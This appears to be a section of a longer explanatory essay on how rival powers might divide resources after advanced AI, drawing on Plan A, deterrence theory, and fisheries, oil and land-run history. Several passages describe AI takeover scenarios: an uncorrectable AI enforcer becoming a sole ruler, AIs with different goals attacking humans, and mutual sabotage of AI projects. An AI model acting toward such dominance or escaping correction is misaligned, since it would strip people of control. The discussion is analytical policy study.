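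A government may think this way for practical reasons, because a rival with ten times its resources might eventually be able to conquer it. Better enforcement would reduce this fear, but it would not change the preference of a government that simply wanted to come first.

The prospect of a division can also start a contest. If everyone expects shares to reflect each party's strength on the day of the agreement, each will spend heavily to look strong by then. In the simple model of arming, this spending wastes half the prize. An early agreement would leave less time for it, and a rule of equal shares would remove much of the reason for it.

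### Kokotajlo's proposed agreement

The most detailed plan for an agreement between the United States and China is *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose researchers include Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. In its scenario, the two countries delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan's main purpose is to slow the race, and it devotes much more space to limiting AI than to dividing future resources.

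Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the scenario, explains the mechanism. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones and move them to data centres that both could inspect. They would set a ceiling on how capable AI systems may be and raise it together. Companies could use AI for very rapid economic growth only in special zones under international monitoring. Growth needs monitoring because a small difference in growth rates soon produces a large difference in size. If the two economies started out equal, and America's grew by 150 percent a year while China's grew by 100 percent, America's would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years.

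In Forethought's terms, such limits could stop the odds from becoming lopsided. If A has a 60 percent chance today and still has a 60 percent chance in ten years, the two countries could gain as much from dividing resources then as they could now. A slowdown could therefore give them more time to agree on a division, as long as the slowdown held.

The plan also prepares for the deal breaking down. Kokotajlo told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the countries should be able to destroy any computing capacity built after the deal, so that they could not use it to race even faster. One way is to give each country a switch that disables the other's new data centres. Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance that something like Plan A will happen at 5 to 20 percent, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

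*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. When the scenario's governments disagree about a risky training method, their presidents bargain, threaten and shout until they reach a compromise. The two governments might not want to give each other switches that could cripple their economies before agreeing on how to settle such disputes. One of the plan's creators replies that he welcomes better ideas, but that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present one. He adds that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China caught up. This fits Forethought's calculation, in which the weaker side gains most from agreeing early, but the stronger side still has to consent.

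*AI 2040* discusses a division of space in an epilogue and a supplement. According to Astral Codex Ten, this placement reflected a fear that talk of auctioning galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. A critical forum post, *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, describes a system that would distribute claims broadly and let people sell them. One version would distribute 10 percent of the resources immediately, 10 percent after a century and 10 percent after a millennium. The supplement warns that people who expect a division based on bargaining power will spend the intelligence explosion competing for position instead of reducing its risks.

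### What governments have discussed

Diplomacy had not reached this point by early December 2026. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), both governments promise to exchange views on the benefits but do not commit to sharing them. In November, according to the American government, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how this would work.

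No government appears to have publicly proposed sharing the resources that advanced AI might bring within reach. *Carving up the future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls discussion of the subject extremely sparse. It considers it much too soon to divide the solar system, but recommends drafting principles now in case governments later have to negotiate in a hurry.

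## What could keep the shares secure?

Suppose two powers, A and B, agree to divide 10,000 units of resources equally, and some years later a breakthrough gives A a 99 percent chance of winning everything in a fight. In Forethought's model, a cautious power with those odds wants about 9,100 units. The agreement gives A 5,000, so A will break the agreement unless something else stops it. B can foresee this and may refuse to sign.

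The commitment problem is most dangerous when a state is about to become stronger than everyone who might punish it. Governments usually keep treaties partly because they fear sanctions and a bad reputation, but Forethought points out that these threats don't matter to a state in that position.

### How large a shift breaks a deal

Not every change in strength leads to war. Powell (2006) worked out how large the change has to be in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Suppose two states, A and B, share an income of 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it and give the winner the rest. At even odds, B can expect 40 a year from fighting now. If A's chance of winning will rise to 70 percent next year, A will insist on at least 56, the amount it could expect from a war. That leaves B with up to 44, so B prefers peace. If A's chance will rise to 80 percent, A will insist on at least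 64 and B can keep at most 36, so B does better to fight now. At 75 percent, B does equally well either way, because waiting would lose it 20 a year, the same amount the war would destroy.

A could offer B the whole 100 this year as compensation. But B would use up that gain after sixteen years and be worse off from then on. It also matters how fast A's chance rises. If it rose by one percentage point a year, B could keep more than 40 a year for the first 25 years, and might value those years more than a slightly higher income in the distant future.

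Powell applies the same reasoning to land that is itself a source of military strength, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. A state can safely give up a little ground if this barely changes its odds of winning a war, but losing a mountain pass may change them enough to make war the better choice. Energy in space could have the same effect. If a division gave A the sun's output now and B a thousand galaxies to be reached later, B would be entitled to far more but might be defenceless within a few years.

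Peace can also fail because deterrence costs too much. If B has 50 a year and must spend 20 of it on deterring A, it has 30 left. A war at even odds would give it 40 on average, and the winner would no longer need an army. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of permanently deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

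In these models, the declining state attacks, while a rising state has every reason to wait. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) object that Germany and Japan were weak but rising when they entered the Second World War. So a division would also need protection against an impatient rising power.

### Owners who are far away

Even an owner with no powerful rival may be unable to hold property she has never visited. The programmer Hal Finney raised this objection to Drexler's Inheritance Day. Homesteaders live on their land, so they notice intruders and can deal with them, but an owner on Earth might not know that someone had moved onto her asteroid. Finney imagined settlers turning asteroids into fortresses while the deeds back home became "so much worthless paper".

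The American government had a similar difficulty in the nineteenth century, when it claimed more land than its army could hold. According to *Homesteading and Property Rights* (Allen 1991), the government gave land away to enforce its claim, because free land drew a rush of settlers into one area and their numbers secured it for less than soldiers would have cost. The rush wasted part of the land's value. But *Establishing Economic Property Rights by Giving Away an Empire* (Allen 2019) argues that quick occupation made federal ownership real, so the government could later sell other land.

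Frymer's *A Rush and a Push and the Land Is Ours* describes how legislators used settlers to outnumber the people who already lived on contested land. This policy demanded little of the government but harmed the people it displaced. The Indian Removal Act of 1830 forced nearly 100,000 people to leave their homes, with reported casualties in the tens of thousands.

Power holders could use Allen's method in space by sending machines to occupy their own shares as soon as the division took effect. This would answer Finney's objection if the machines stayed loyal to owners who might be light years away. But a power holder whose machines arrived first could also occupy its neighbours' shares.

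Distant owners can sometimes enforce their claims. *The Political Economy of Land Privatization in Argentina and Australia, 1810-1850* (Dye and La Croix, 2012) compares two governments that hoped to raise money from public grassland. In New South Wales, the government allowed settlement only inside an official boundary, because the cost of enforcing its claims rose with distance. Colonists took huge areas beyond the boundary in the 1830s, and by mid-century the government had recognised their claims. In Buenos Aires, the army led the advance, and settlers generally got their titles from the government. Dye and La Croix attribute the contrast partly to the greater danger of attack by Indigenous peoples in Argentina, which made settlers more willing to pay for official protection. Settlers in space who could defend themselves would, like the Australian colonists, have little reason to respect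 a distant owner's title.

A division set by treaty can fail when the balance of power shifts, as it did between the United States and Native American tribes. *Late Homesteading* (Allen and Leonard, 2024) reports that several tribes of the Great Plains kept enormous territories under early treaties because the government was not strong enough to take them. After the Civil War, the government's military advantage grew quickly and railways made the land more valuable. The tribes refused to renegotiate, and the government began to confiscate their land.

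The courts could still have ordered the government to give the land back. Allen and Leonard argue that the government encouraged homesteading on disputed land to prevent this. Once farmers had built houses there, a tribe that won its case could expect money but not the land. Of the 1.27 million homesteads in their data, 63 percent date from after 1895, when the frontier was already secure. These late homesteads were concentrated where the government's legal claim was weakest. A court that can only award compensation years later therefore offers little protection to an owner who wants a place to live in her own way.

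### Retaliation and mutual vulnerability

A and B could try to ensure that neither ever reaches a 99 percent chance of victory. Under what Forethought calls iterative growth, both sides expand in step, and each answers a small breach by the other with a small punishment. If A would gain 5 units once by cheating but lose 1 unit a year to retaliation, it should keep the agreement as long as it cares about more than the next five years. This works only if each side can see what the other is building, no single breach can be decisive, and both are patient. The American and Soviet treaties limiting nuclear arsenals worked roughly this way, with satellites and inspectors to check compliance.

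Missiles are large and take a long time to build. AI systems might improve much faster, and one side might develop the decisive technology in secret. If a hidden project doubled its capabilities every month and inspectors came every three months, those capabilities could grow eightfold between visits.

Each side could also keep the ability to destroy what the other might win. If A is cautious and expects victory to leave it with fewer than about 5,450 units, even a 99 percent chance of winning is worth less to it than the 5,000 it already has. If A is ambitious and values every unit equally, the limit is about 5,050. B can therefore deter either kind of rival if it can reliably destroy about half of the prize. Unusually, this protection works almost equally well against both.

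It also explains why the superpowers once agreed to limit their defences against nuclear missiles. A state that could shield itself might be tempted to strike. Forethought mentions a similar proposal for AI by Hendrycks and colleagues, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under this proposal, states deter a bid for dominance by staying able to sabotage one another's AI projects.

Deterrence could fail because A's breakthrough might be a way to disable B's means of retaliation. It also has to work for as long as the division lasts. If it had a 0.1 percent chance each year of failing through accident or misjudgment, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand years would be 63 percent.

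### Machines that carry out the treaty

Once B has lost, it gains nothing by destroying what A has won, so A may doubt that B would do it. Forethought suggests that B could have AI systems retaliate even when retaliation no longer serves any purpose. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand", a system for launching nuclear missiles after a devastating attack, was a crude version of this. An AI system could match its response to the size of the breach.

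A could similarly bind itself while the odds are still even, by installing AI systems that would damage its own industry if it ever broke the agreement. Years later, when A had a 99 percent chance of winning, that damage would outweigh the gains from victory. A has a good reason to accept this, because B might otherwise refuse to sign.

But B must be able to check that A's systems will do what A has promised, and that A isn't building a second industry beyond those systems' reach. Error is also a danger, because leaders who cannot stop a machine from punishing a real breach also cannot stop it from acting on a false alarm.

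A and B could instead build an enforcer together. Forethought imagines an impartial military controlled by AI systems that are bound to uphold the agreement and keep order. Such a force has never been feasible, because any force strong enough to police the great powers is worth capturing. Forethought thinks AI could change this if both sides helped design the system and could verify its motives and make it resistant to tampering. No one can yet verify an AI system's motives reliably enough for a government to risk its survival on the result.

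The enforcer would also need to grow. If it started ten times as strong as each power but stayed the same while they doubled every year, it would be weaker than either after four years. It would therefore need a steady portion of everyone's resources, which amounts to a tax.

Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination of these mechanisms could work, but it warns that leaders may find them too strange to rely on. An expiry date would make an agreement easier to sign, but the parties might then race to be the strongest when it expired.

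### Is the enforcer a singleton?

An enforcer that nobody could defeat would be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, but a singleton can leave room for many value systems. Pluralism depends on whether the enforcer can decide how people live.

The owners could limit the enforcer's strength. Suppose ten owners each have a military strength of 5, and the enforcer has 20. The enforcer can defeat any three owners together, so it can stop a few robbers. It can't impose a creed on everyone, because five owners who resisted together would be stronger. For the same reason, it couldn't stop five owners from robbing the other five. Making the enforcer stronger would protect minorities better from their neighbours but leave everyone with less protection from the enforcer.

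The parties could also limit its authority to a short list of tasks, such as defending borders, protecting the right to leave and preventing anyone from building weapons that could destroy everything. Forethought suggests that early deals could settle who owns what without settling how it will be used. One body could judge whether an owner had broken the rules while another controlled the use of force, so that an error or a corrupt design in either would not be enough to take away a share.

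A short list of rules will eventually miss something, so someone must be able to amend it. If any seven of the ten owners could change the rules, they could vote to take the other three's shares, but if every change needed all ten votes, one owner could block a defence against a new danger. The American constitution deals with a similar problem by allowing amendments with less than unanimous support but forbidding any that deprive a state of its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. A division could likewise let a majority change the methods of enforcement but require an owner's consent for any change to her share.

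Such rules restrain an enforcer only if it wants to follow them or someone can compel it to. No one could compel an AI enforcer that was stronger than everyone else, so it would have to care about the limits themselves. If its designers got this wrong, the owners might have no way to correct it, and the division would have created the sole ruler it was meant to prevent.

### Growing dependence and rights for AIs

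Powers that need one another have less reason to fight. Members of the European Union merged their trade policies and competition rules, and many also gave up their currencies, partly to make war between them less likely. Forethought suggests that rival powers could also combine functions they now perform separately. Goldstein and Salib have proposed that rival powers develop frontier AI together.

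A's dependence on B protects B only while what B provides is hard to replace. If A's factories could switch to making any product within a month, A would lose little by breaking with B. The self-sufficient communities that Drexler expected would also lack this reason for peace.

Salib and Goldstein have also applied the idea of peace through trade to conflict between humans and AIs that have different goals. They argue that, by default, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace to attacking each other. Suppose peace is worth 30 to each side. If only one attacks, it gets 50 and the other gets nothing, and if both attack, each gets 10. Each side then gets 50 instead of 30 by attacking if the other is peaceful, and 10 instead of nothing if the other attacks.

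Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They think a right not to be harmed would do much less, because it would not let AIs trade. With property and contracts, an AI can work for a payment and expect to keep it. If a successful attack is worth 50, and trade adds 5 a year to what each side already gains from peace, then peace is worth more than attacking once trade lasts more than four years.

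This removes the main reason to attack first, but a side might still attack out of fear. In the example, a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, since it gets 10 instead of nothing. Each side needs some reason to believe that the other also expects to gain from peace.

The larger doubt is whether humans would have anything to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI could be better than humans at everything and still gain from trade. For example, an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers, and which has a limited supply of chips, might have humans maintain its servers so that it could use every chip for mathematics. In return, it could give them a vaccine that took it almost no effort to invent. But this works only while using human labour takes fewer of the AI's resources than building another robot. If AIs could make new workers for every task with few resources,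 and needed the land and energy that humans live on, trade would no longer protect humans. Salib and Goldstein accept that there are no guarantees, but they expect useful trade to last longer than most people assume.

### Keeping a promise when it no longer pays

All these methods are meant to leave each party better off keeping the agreement than breaking it. The philosopher John Rawls doubted that a just society could rest on such incentives alone. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he distinguished a modus vivendi, in which rivals keep the peace because neither can expect to do better by fighting, from an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions or philosophies support the same basic rules for their own moral reasons.

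Rawls's example was religious toleration in sixteenth-century Europe. Catholics and Protestants both believed a ruler should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy. They tolerated each other where neither could win, but either side would have ended toleration once it became dominant. In an overlapping consensus, a Catholic and a Protestant might each believe their own faith forbids forced conversion, so they would keep tolerating each other even if one group grew to 90 percent of the population.

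The division between A and B is a modus vivendi if A keeps it only while its chance of winning a fight is below about 92 percent. Above that, a cautious power would rather fight than accept half. To keep the agreement even when its chance of winning is 99 percent, A must value honouring it at least as much as an 82 percent increase in its resources. Many people would not rob a neighbour for that much, even if they were sure of getting away with it, but governments have shown less restraint.

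Rawls thought that a modus vivendi could grow into something more stable. People who first accept toleration reluctantly may come to value it after living with it for a generation or two. An intelligence explosion might shift the balance of power within a few years, which would leave little time for such a change. The parties might need to build respect for the agreement into their AI systems from the start. Holders of some value systems could never come to value toleration, because those systems require everyone to live by one creed. They would keep the peace only as long as someone could stop them from breaking it.

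### When defence is easier than attack

If defence were much easier than attack, a division would depend less on trust. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple model of this in a draft paper on how many superintelligent AIs will share the future. In their model, the first powerful AI can overpower the next if it can prepare and carry out an attack before the second AI exists and has built a defence. The first AI almost certainly wins if its rival is about 60 days behind, an attack takes about 6 days and a defence takes 3. It almost never wins if the rival is only 15 days behind and an attack takes 30.

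They suspect that attackers have the advantage in cyber warfare when neither side invests much. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. The attack fails only if they find the same flaw, which has a 1 percent chance of happening. If the defender instead finds and repairs 99 flaws, the attack has only a 1 percent chance of succeeding. Power holders who wanted a secure division could therefore spend jointly on finding and repairing flaws.

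Distance could help defenders even more. A fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need 40 years to reach a star four light years away. The defenders could see it leave after four years and would then have 36 years to prepare. In the model's terms, a rival could start decades behind and still be ready. Even a small owner might then survive without an enforcer, and a sudden lead would no longer give A a 99 percent chance of winning.

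Faster weapons would reduce this advantage. At 99 percent of the speed of light, the defenders would have only about two weeks' warning, and each kilogram of the weapon would strike with the energy of roughly 130 million tons of TNT. But an object moving at that speed can only destroy, so an attacker who wanted the star system's resources would have to slow down first and arrive with enough machines to win. Distance therefore protects owners better against conquest than against destruction. It gives no warning of a harmful computer program sent by radio, though the defenders could refuse to run it.

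An advantage for defence would protect whoever held a star, whether or not they had a right to it. If A's machines reached B's star first and built Finney's fortresses there, B might never be able to remove them. So the parties would have to agree on the shares, and on a way to control who launches what, before the first ships left. Enforcement would also be very slow, because our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. An enforcer would need local branches that kept the same aims for thousands of years without instructions from home.

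### Threats behind secure borders

A power holder can also extort others without crossing any border. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of Bob, who cares a great deal about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whatever he decides, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

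Suppose Alice could breed and torment animals using 1 unit of resources, and Bob would give 100 units to prevent it. If she demands 50 and he believes her threat, he may hand them over, and other owners will learn that such threats work. Settling who owns what would not stop her, because she would use only her own land and Bob would give up his property by agreement. Forethought fears that people with the best values might lose most of their resources this way, since they may be less willing to make threats.

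Threats that someone carries out could do even more damage. A world that spent 99 percent of its resources on good lives and 1 percent on carrying out threats would still be worse than nothing if each unit spent on threats did more than 99 times as much harm as each other unit did good. Forethought says there is very little public writing on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

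Some methods of securing a division would make this problem worse. An AI system that reliably carries out a treaty could also reliably carry out a threat, which makes the threat more believable. Bob could use a similar system to commit himself never to give in, so that Alice would gain nothing by threatening him. But if Alice had already committed herself, or didn't believe him, the animals would suffer anyway.

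The owners could ban threats of this kind, but Forethought doubts that they would all accept an effective ban or that it would last. Threats can also resemble moral trade. If Alice already keeps animals in terrible conditions because it is cheap, Bob may reasonably pay her to treat them better, but if she does it only to be paid, she is extorting him. An outside judge might be unable to tell the difference. A ban on extreme cruelty for any reason would be easier to apply. As well as policing borders, though, the enforcer would need inspectors inside every share and the power to intervene there. Around distant stars that nobody could invade, the inspectors would have to arrive with the first settlers.

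## What happened when fixed shares replaced races for natural resources?

Governments have several times replaced, or tried to replace, a race for a natural resource with fixed shares, and economists have measured some of the results. Fisheries, oil fields and the farmland of Oklahoma are among the best-studied cases. The claimants were rarely violent, but they spent heavily on trying to reach the resource first, as power holders do in a scramble.

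### The race to fish

Many governments protect fish by limiting the total catch. Boats may fish until the fleet has landed, say, 1,000 tons, and then the season closes. Suppose 100 identical boats land 10 tons each. If one owner buys an engine that doubles his rate of catch, he lands almost 20 tons. Once the other owners have bought the same engine, each boat lands 10 tons again, but the season is half as long and every owner has an engine to pay for.

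By the early 1990s, racing had shortened the halibut season off much of Alaska to two or three days a year. Crews went out in storms because they could not wait for better weather, and processors froze most of the fish because it all arrived at once.

In the 1970s, the economist Francis Christy suggested dividing the total catch among individuals, an arrangement now called catch shares. If the total is 1,000 tons, the owner of a 1 percent share can land his 10 tons in March or October, and a faster engine does not entitle him to more. Alaska introduced individual halibut quotas in 1995, and the season grew to about eight months.

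*Catch shares slow the race to fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) matched 39 American fisheries that had adopted catch shares with similar fisheries that had not. On average, catch shares slowed the race and spread the catch over a longer season. But *Slowing the race to fish*, an essay by the same researchers, reports that a few seasons became shorter, mostly for cheaper species in waters where boats catch several kinds of fish. Crews may have hurried through the cheap fish to leave more time for the valuable ones.

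Catch shares may also protect the fish. Someone who owns 1 percent of every future catch loses money if the stock collapses, whereas someone with no secure share has reason to lobby for a larger quota now. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) compared 121 fisheries that had catch shares by 2003 with about 11,000 that did not. It counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch had fallen below a tenth of its previous record. By 2003, about 27 percent of the world's fisheries had collapsed, but the rate was about half as high among those with catch shares as among the others.

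Governments might have chosen healthier fisheries for catch shares. Costello and colleagues checked for this by comparing fisheries in the same ecosystems or with related species, and by comparing each fishery with its own past. The results were similar. The proportion of fisheries without catch shares in collapse grew by about half a percentage point a year, and each year under catch shares roughly cancelled that increase. They estimated that if every fishery had switched in 1970, only 9 percent would have been in collapse by 2003.

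That estimate probably overstates the effect of dividing the catch into shares. Catch shares always come with a limit on the total catch, and many of the other fisheries had no effective limit, so some of the benefit may have come from catching fewer fish rather than from dividing the catch. The evidence that shares slow the race is stronger, because the American study directly examined the timing of the catch.

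### Who stopped fishing

Fleets with fixed shares don't have to race for the catch, so they need fewer boats. When catch shares began in Alaska's Bristol Bay red king crab fishery in 2005, the fleet shrank from about 250 boats to about 90 in a single season. Owners who stopped fishing could sell or lease their quota, but most deckhands had none and got nothing if they lost their jobs. The remaining crews had steadier work, but anyone starting a fishing business now had to buy or lease a share first.

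Birkenbach and colleagues acknowledge that some of the cost savings from catch shares come from this kind of consolidation, which may not benefit the whole fishing community. They are more encouraged by higher prices, because a longer season lets fishermen sell more of the catch fresh and brings more money into the local economy.

Small boats can survive if the rules protect them. Alaska's halibut programme divided quotas into classes by boat length and capped how much anyone could own, so a company with large vessels could not buy out every small boat. The number of owners has still fallen by more than a third. The caps also prevent some sales that would have suited both sides.

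The first allocation also creates winners. Managers usually base shares on past catches, which rewards those who raced hardest. Fishermen who expect such a rule may catch extra fish to build up a record, which is the same problem as arming before a division. Equal shares would avoid this, although lifelong fishermen might think it unfair to get no more than a newcomer.

### One reservoir, many wells

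Oil flows underground towards wherever someone is pumping. Under an American legal principle called the rule of capture, it belongs to whoever brings it to the surface, so a landowner who leaves oil in the ground may lose it to a neighbour's well. *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) reports that, as a result, a one-acre lot in Kilgore, Texas, had 27 producing wells.

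The race wastes oil as well as money. Gas dissolved in the oil keeps it thin and helps push it up the wells. When many owners pump quickly, the pressure drops and the gas escapes, leaving thick oil that may stay in the rock permanently. In the Kelly-Snyder field in Texas, pressure fell by 46 percent in five years.

Owners can prevent this through unitization, in which one firm runs the whole field and everyone takes an agreed percentage of the profits. The operator then has no reason to hurry or to drill more wells than the field needs. A trade journal estimated in the 1940s that some fields would yield two to five times as much oil if owners unitized them early enough.

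An incomplete agreement can still leave large costs. The owners of the Slaughter field in west Texas failed to agree on one plan, so they split the field into 28 separately run areas. To stop oil from crossing between areas, they drilled 427 wells along the boundaries and pumped in water, which cost more than $150 million. None of these wells was needed for production; like arms, they only protected what the owners already had.

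### Before and after drilling

In *Oil field unitization*, Wiggins and Libecap (1985) found that private negotiations generally fail even though owners have much to gain from agreeing, mainly because each owner knows things about its own tract that the others cannot check.

Suppose two firms own equal halves of a field that will produce oil worth 100 if they race and 150 under a single plan. Before anyone has drilled, each expects to get 50 from the race, so both gain if they divide the 150 equally. After drilling, one firm's engineers think its half would produce 80 of the 100, and the other firm's think theirs would produce 75. Together the firms now want at least 155, but the plan would produce only 150. Fearon's overconfident states fail to agree for the same reason.

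In negotiations over the Prentice field in west Texas, engineers' estimates of how porous the rock was differed by 60 to 100 percent, which helped to delay an agreement for nine years. A firm could not settle the dispute by sharing its records, because the other firms suspected that it had slanted them.

The owners also have to get the shares right the first time. Once a single operator has closed some wells and moved others, nobody can tell whose tract the oil would have come from, so the owners can't use later production to correct the shares.

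Libecap and Wiggins compared three states with different rules. Most of Wyoming's oil land belonged to the federal government, which encouraged firms to form a unit before they drilled. Oklahoma and Texas allowed units only on land where drilling had already proved there was oil.

| | Wyoming | Oklahoma | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| When owners could form a unit | Before drilling | After the field was developed | After the field was developed |
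| Consent needed | A majority | 63 percent, weighted by acreage, from 1951 | Everyone |
| Output from fieldwide units, 1948 | 58% | 9% | 0% |
| Output from fieldwide units, 1975 | 82% | 38% | 20% |

Large fields have more owners and are harder to unitize, while nearly empty ones are easier because there is less to disagree about. After allowing for field size and depletion, Libecap and Wiggins estimated that in 1975 the federal rules put Wyoming 59 percentage points ahead of Texas, and that Oklahoma's rules put it 14 points ahead.

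This is the most direct evidence that an early division is easier, but timing wasn't the only difference between the states. The federal government earned royalties from its land, so it wanted the fields run efficiently. It also rewarded firms that formed units by extending their leases and exempting them from limits on how much land they could hold. And Wyoming had fewer small firms, which were the main opponents of unitization elsewhere.

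Older fields on federal land, where drilling came before negotiations, offer a better comparison. The exemption from the acreage limits still applied there, but talks dragged on and often broke down, as they did in Texas. Wyoming's largest field, Salt Creek, was discovered in 1917 and had no unit until 1939. The rewards alone were evidently not enough to secure agreement once the owners knew something about their tracts.

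Agreement became easier again near the end of a field's life, when years of production had shown everyone what each tract was worth. By then, the owners had lost most of what they could have gained by cooperating. So owners agreed most easily when they knew almost nothing or almost everything about the tracts' value. Rivals in an AI race might likewise find agreement hardest in the years when each has secret evidence about its own progress.

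The early agreements in Wyoming fixed the rule for calculating shares in advance, but not every owner's final percentage. The firms first split exploration costs by how much land each had leased. When they found oil, the owners of the proven area shared the revenue by acreage, and other tracts joined only if drilling showed they had oil worth extracting. An owner could therefore sign without fearing that a rich tract would have to subsidise barren ones.

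### Why small oil firms resisted

A large company with many tracts in a field could accept a formula that undervalued one of them, because the formula would probably overvalue another. A small firm whose only tract was a rich one had no such protection. Division by acreage would also have ended a political advantage that small firms had in Texas. Regulators let them drill more densely than the rules normally allowed, and output quotas depended partly on the number of wells, so a small owner could drain oil from under its neighbours.

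Texas had many small producers, and they blocked compulsory unitization for decades. In Oklahoma, they were weaker and failed to stop it. In a sample of 261 Oklahoma units, 51 percent had gone ahead without everyone's approval. Opponents tried to repeal the Oklahoma law in 1947 and then challenged it in the state supreme court, even though the first units formed under it greatly increased output.

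The strength of small firms may be only part of the explanation. *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization* argues that landownership patterns in the two states also mattered, and Weaver (1986) points out that Texas eventually achieved substantial unitization without a compulsory law. But this process was slow and often left a field divided into several parts.

### The run and the lottery

At noon on 22 April 1889, a gunshot on the border of the Unassigned Lands, in what is now Oklahoma, started a race for free farms of up to 160 acres. People on horses, wagons and trains rushed for about 12,000 plots. Land records suggest that there were far fewer racers than the tens of thousands newspapers described. Some people, who became known as "sooners", had crossed the line early and hidden near the plots they wanted. According to *Order and Disorder* (1993), a history of the runs, contemporaries claimed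 that as many as half of the successful claimants had cheated in this way.

Several more runs followed, with similar disputes and some violence. When the government opened another two million acres in 1901, it held a lottery to replace what Ethan Allen Hitchcock, the Secretary of the Interior, called "the old method of wild scramble" (quoted in HistoryNet). According to the U.S. Census Bureau (2024), nearly 170,000 people registered in under three weeks, and officials drew more than 6,500 names. People chose plots in the order their names were drawn, so speed no longer helped.

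But the lottery still gave people a reason to spend money on entering. Suppose a claim was worth $1,300. With about one chance in 26 of winning, registration was worth $50. If each of the 170,000 entrants spent $50 on travel and lost wages, they would together have spent $8.5 million, about as much as all the claims were worth. A run adds the costs of racing and of fighting over who arrived first.

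Bohanon and Coelho (1998), in *The Costs of Free Land*, concluded that under both the run and the lottery, participants used up some, and perhaps all, of the land's value in trying to get it, though the real costs of the two methods differed. The waste was probably lower than popular accounts imply, because fewer people raced than those accounts suggest and many plots attracted no race. Allen and Leonard (2020), in *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, used records of more than 73,000 claims to study when settlers claimed land, and found that they took the better land sooner. In the 1892 run, about four-fifths of the land remained unclaimed at the end of the first day.

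Dividing resources among a fixed list of people would spare them the expense of entering as well as the expense of racing. If 170,000 named people had each received a ticket by post, nobody would have needed to take a train. The list would have to close before anyone could profit by joining it, which is why Drexler was concerned about people having more children before Inheritance Day.

### Who was left out

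The 1901 rules in effect excluded married women (Poulos, 2022, *Gender gaps in frontier entrepreneurship*). The tribes whose land it had been, including the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache, lost the most. An 1867 treaty had promised them that nobody could take more of their reservation unless three-quarters of their adult men signed an agreement. The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued Interior Secretary Hitchcock, arguing that the government did not have the signatures. The lottery went ahead anyway, and in 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override the treaty. The government therefore made settlers respect one another's shares but was free to ignore a division it had agreed to with the tribes.

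### How long a bad division lasts

In the early nineteenth century, Georgia surveyed its frontier into a grid and allotted the plots in advance, using different sizes in different areas. Settlers could sell their land, so in principle trade could have corrected a poor first allocation. Bleakley and Ferrie (2012), in *Land Openings on the Georgia Frontier*, found instead that farms kept to the original sizes for decades, and that poorly chosen sizes reduced the land's value by about 20 percent.

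How owners first acquire land may also have lasting effects. Mattheis and Raz (2021), in *There's No Such Thing As Free Land*, found that areas where more settlers got free farms under the Homestead Act of 1862 are poorer and more rural today. The Act required settlers to live on the land and farm it for five years. *Property Right Acquisition and Path Dependence* compares such farms with land that the government sold for cash, and suggests that the early homesteaders often hindered later development, although they had the same legal rights as the buyers.

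This supports Goldstein and Salib's worry about badly sized shares and weakens their confidence that trade would soon repair a bad division. Still, a 20 percent loss is modest compared with the simple model of arming, where half the prize is wasted, and the loss disappears as owners gradually buy and combine plots.

### When nobody stands above the claimants

Power holders would have the same reason as fishermen to stop racing if speed no longer increased their shares. They could also agree on a formula before they know whom it will favour, as the Wyoming firms did. If each owned part of the others' AI projects, they might worry as little about the details as an oil company with tracts all over a field.

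It would be harder for power holders to keep such an agreement. A fisherman who catches twice his quota only gets richer, whereas a power holder that captures extra energy might become able to conquer the others. The claimants to fish, oil and farmland also wanted broadly the same thing, so they could usually settle a disagreement with money. Even so, Smith and Libecap (2001) argue in *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool* that voluntary unitization may fail to end the waste when a field contains both oil and gas. An owner of the gas may want to sell it at once, while an owner of the oil wants the gas left underground to maintain the pressure. Power holders with different values could similarly disagree about how to use something they share.

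In all three cases, a government also had authority over the claimants. Governments counted the fish, forced reluctant oil firms into units and registered the farms. Rival great powers would be more like the oil owners in Texas, where a single firm could refuse to join a unit. Costello and colleagues note that catch shares are easiest to introduce within 200 miles of the coast, where one country has authority, although some international agreements try to do something similar farther out.

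An agreement on fixed shares can fail when the fish move, as happened with mackerel in the north-east Atlantic. The European Union, Norway and the Faroe Islands had shared out most of the catch when, in the late 2000s, large numbers of mackerel began to move into Icelandic waters. Iceland caught about 4,000 tons in 2006 and more than 100,000 in 2008, and it set its own quota outside the agreement. No court or police force could make either Iceland or the other governments accept a smaller share. They argued over the percentages for years, and during that time the combined catch regularly exceeded what scientists advised.

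## What happened when powers divided territory among themselves?

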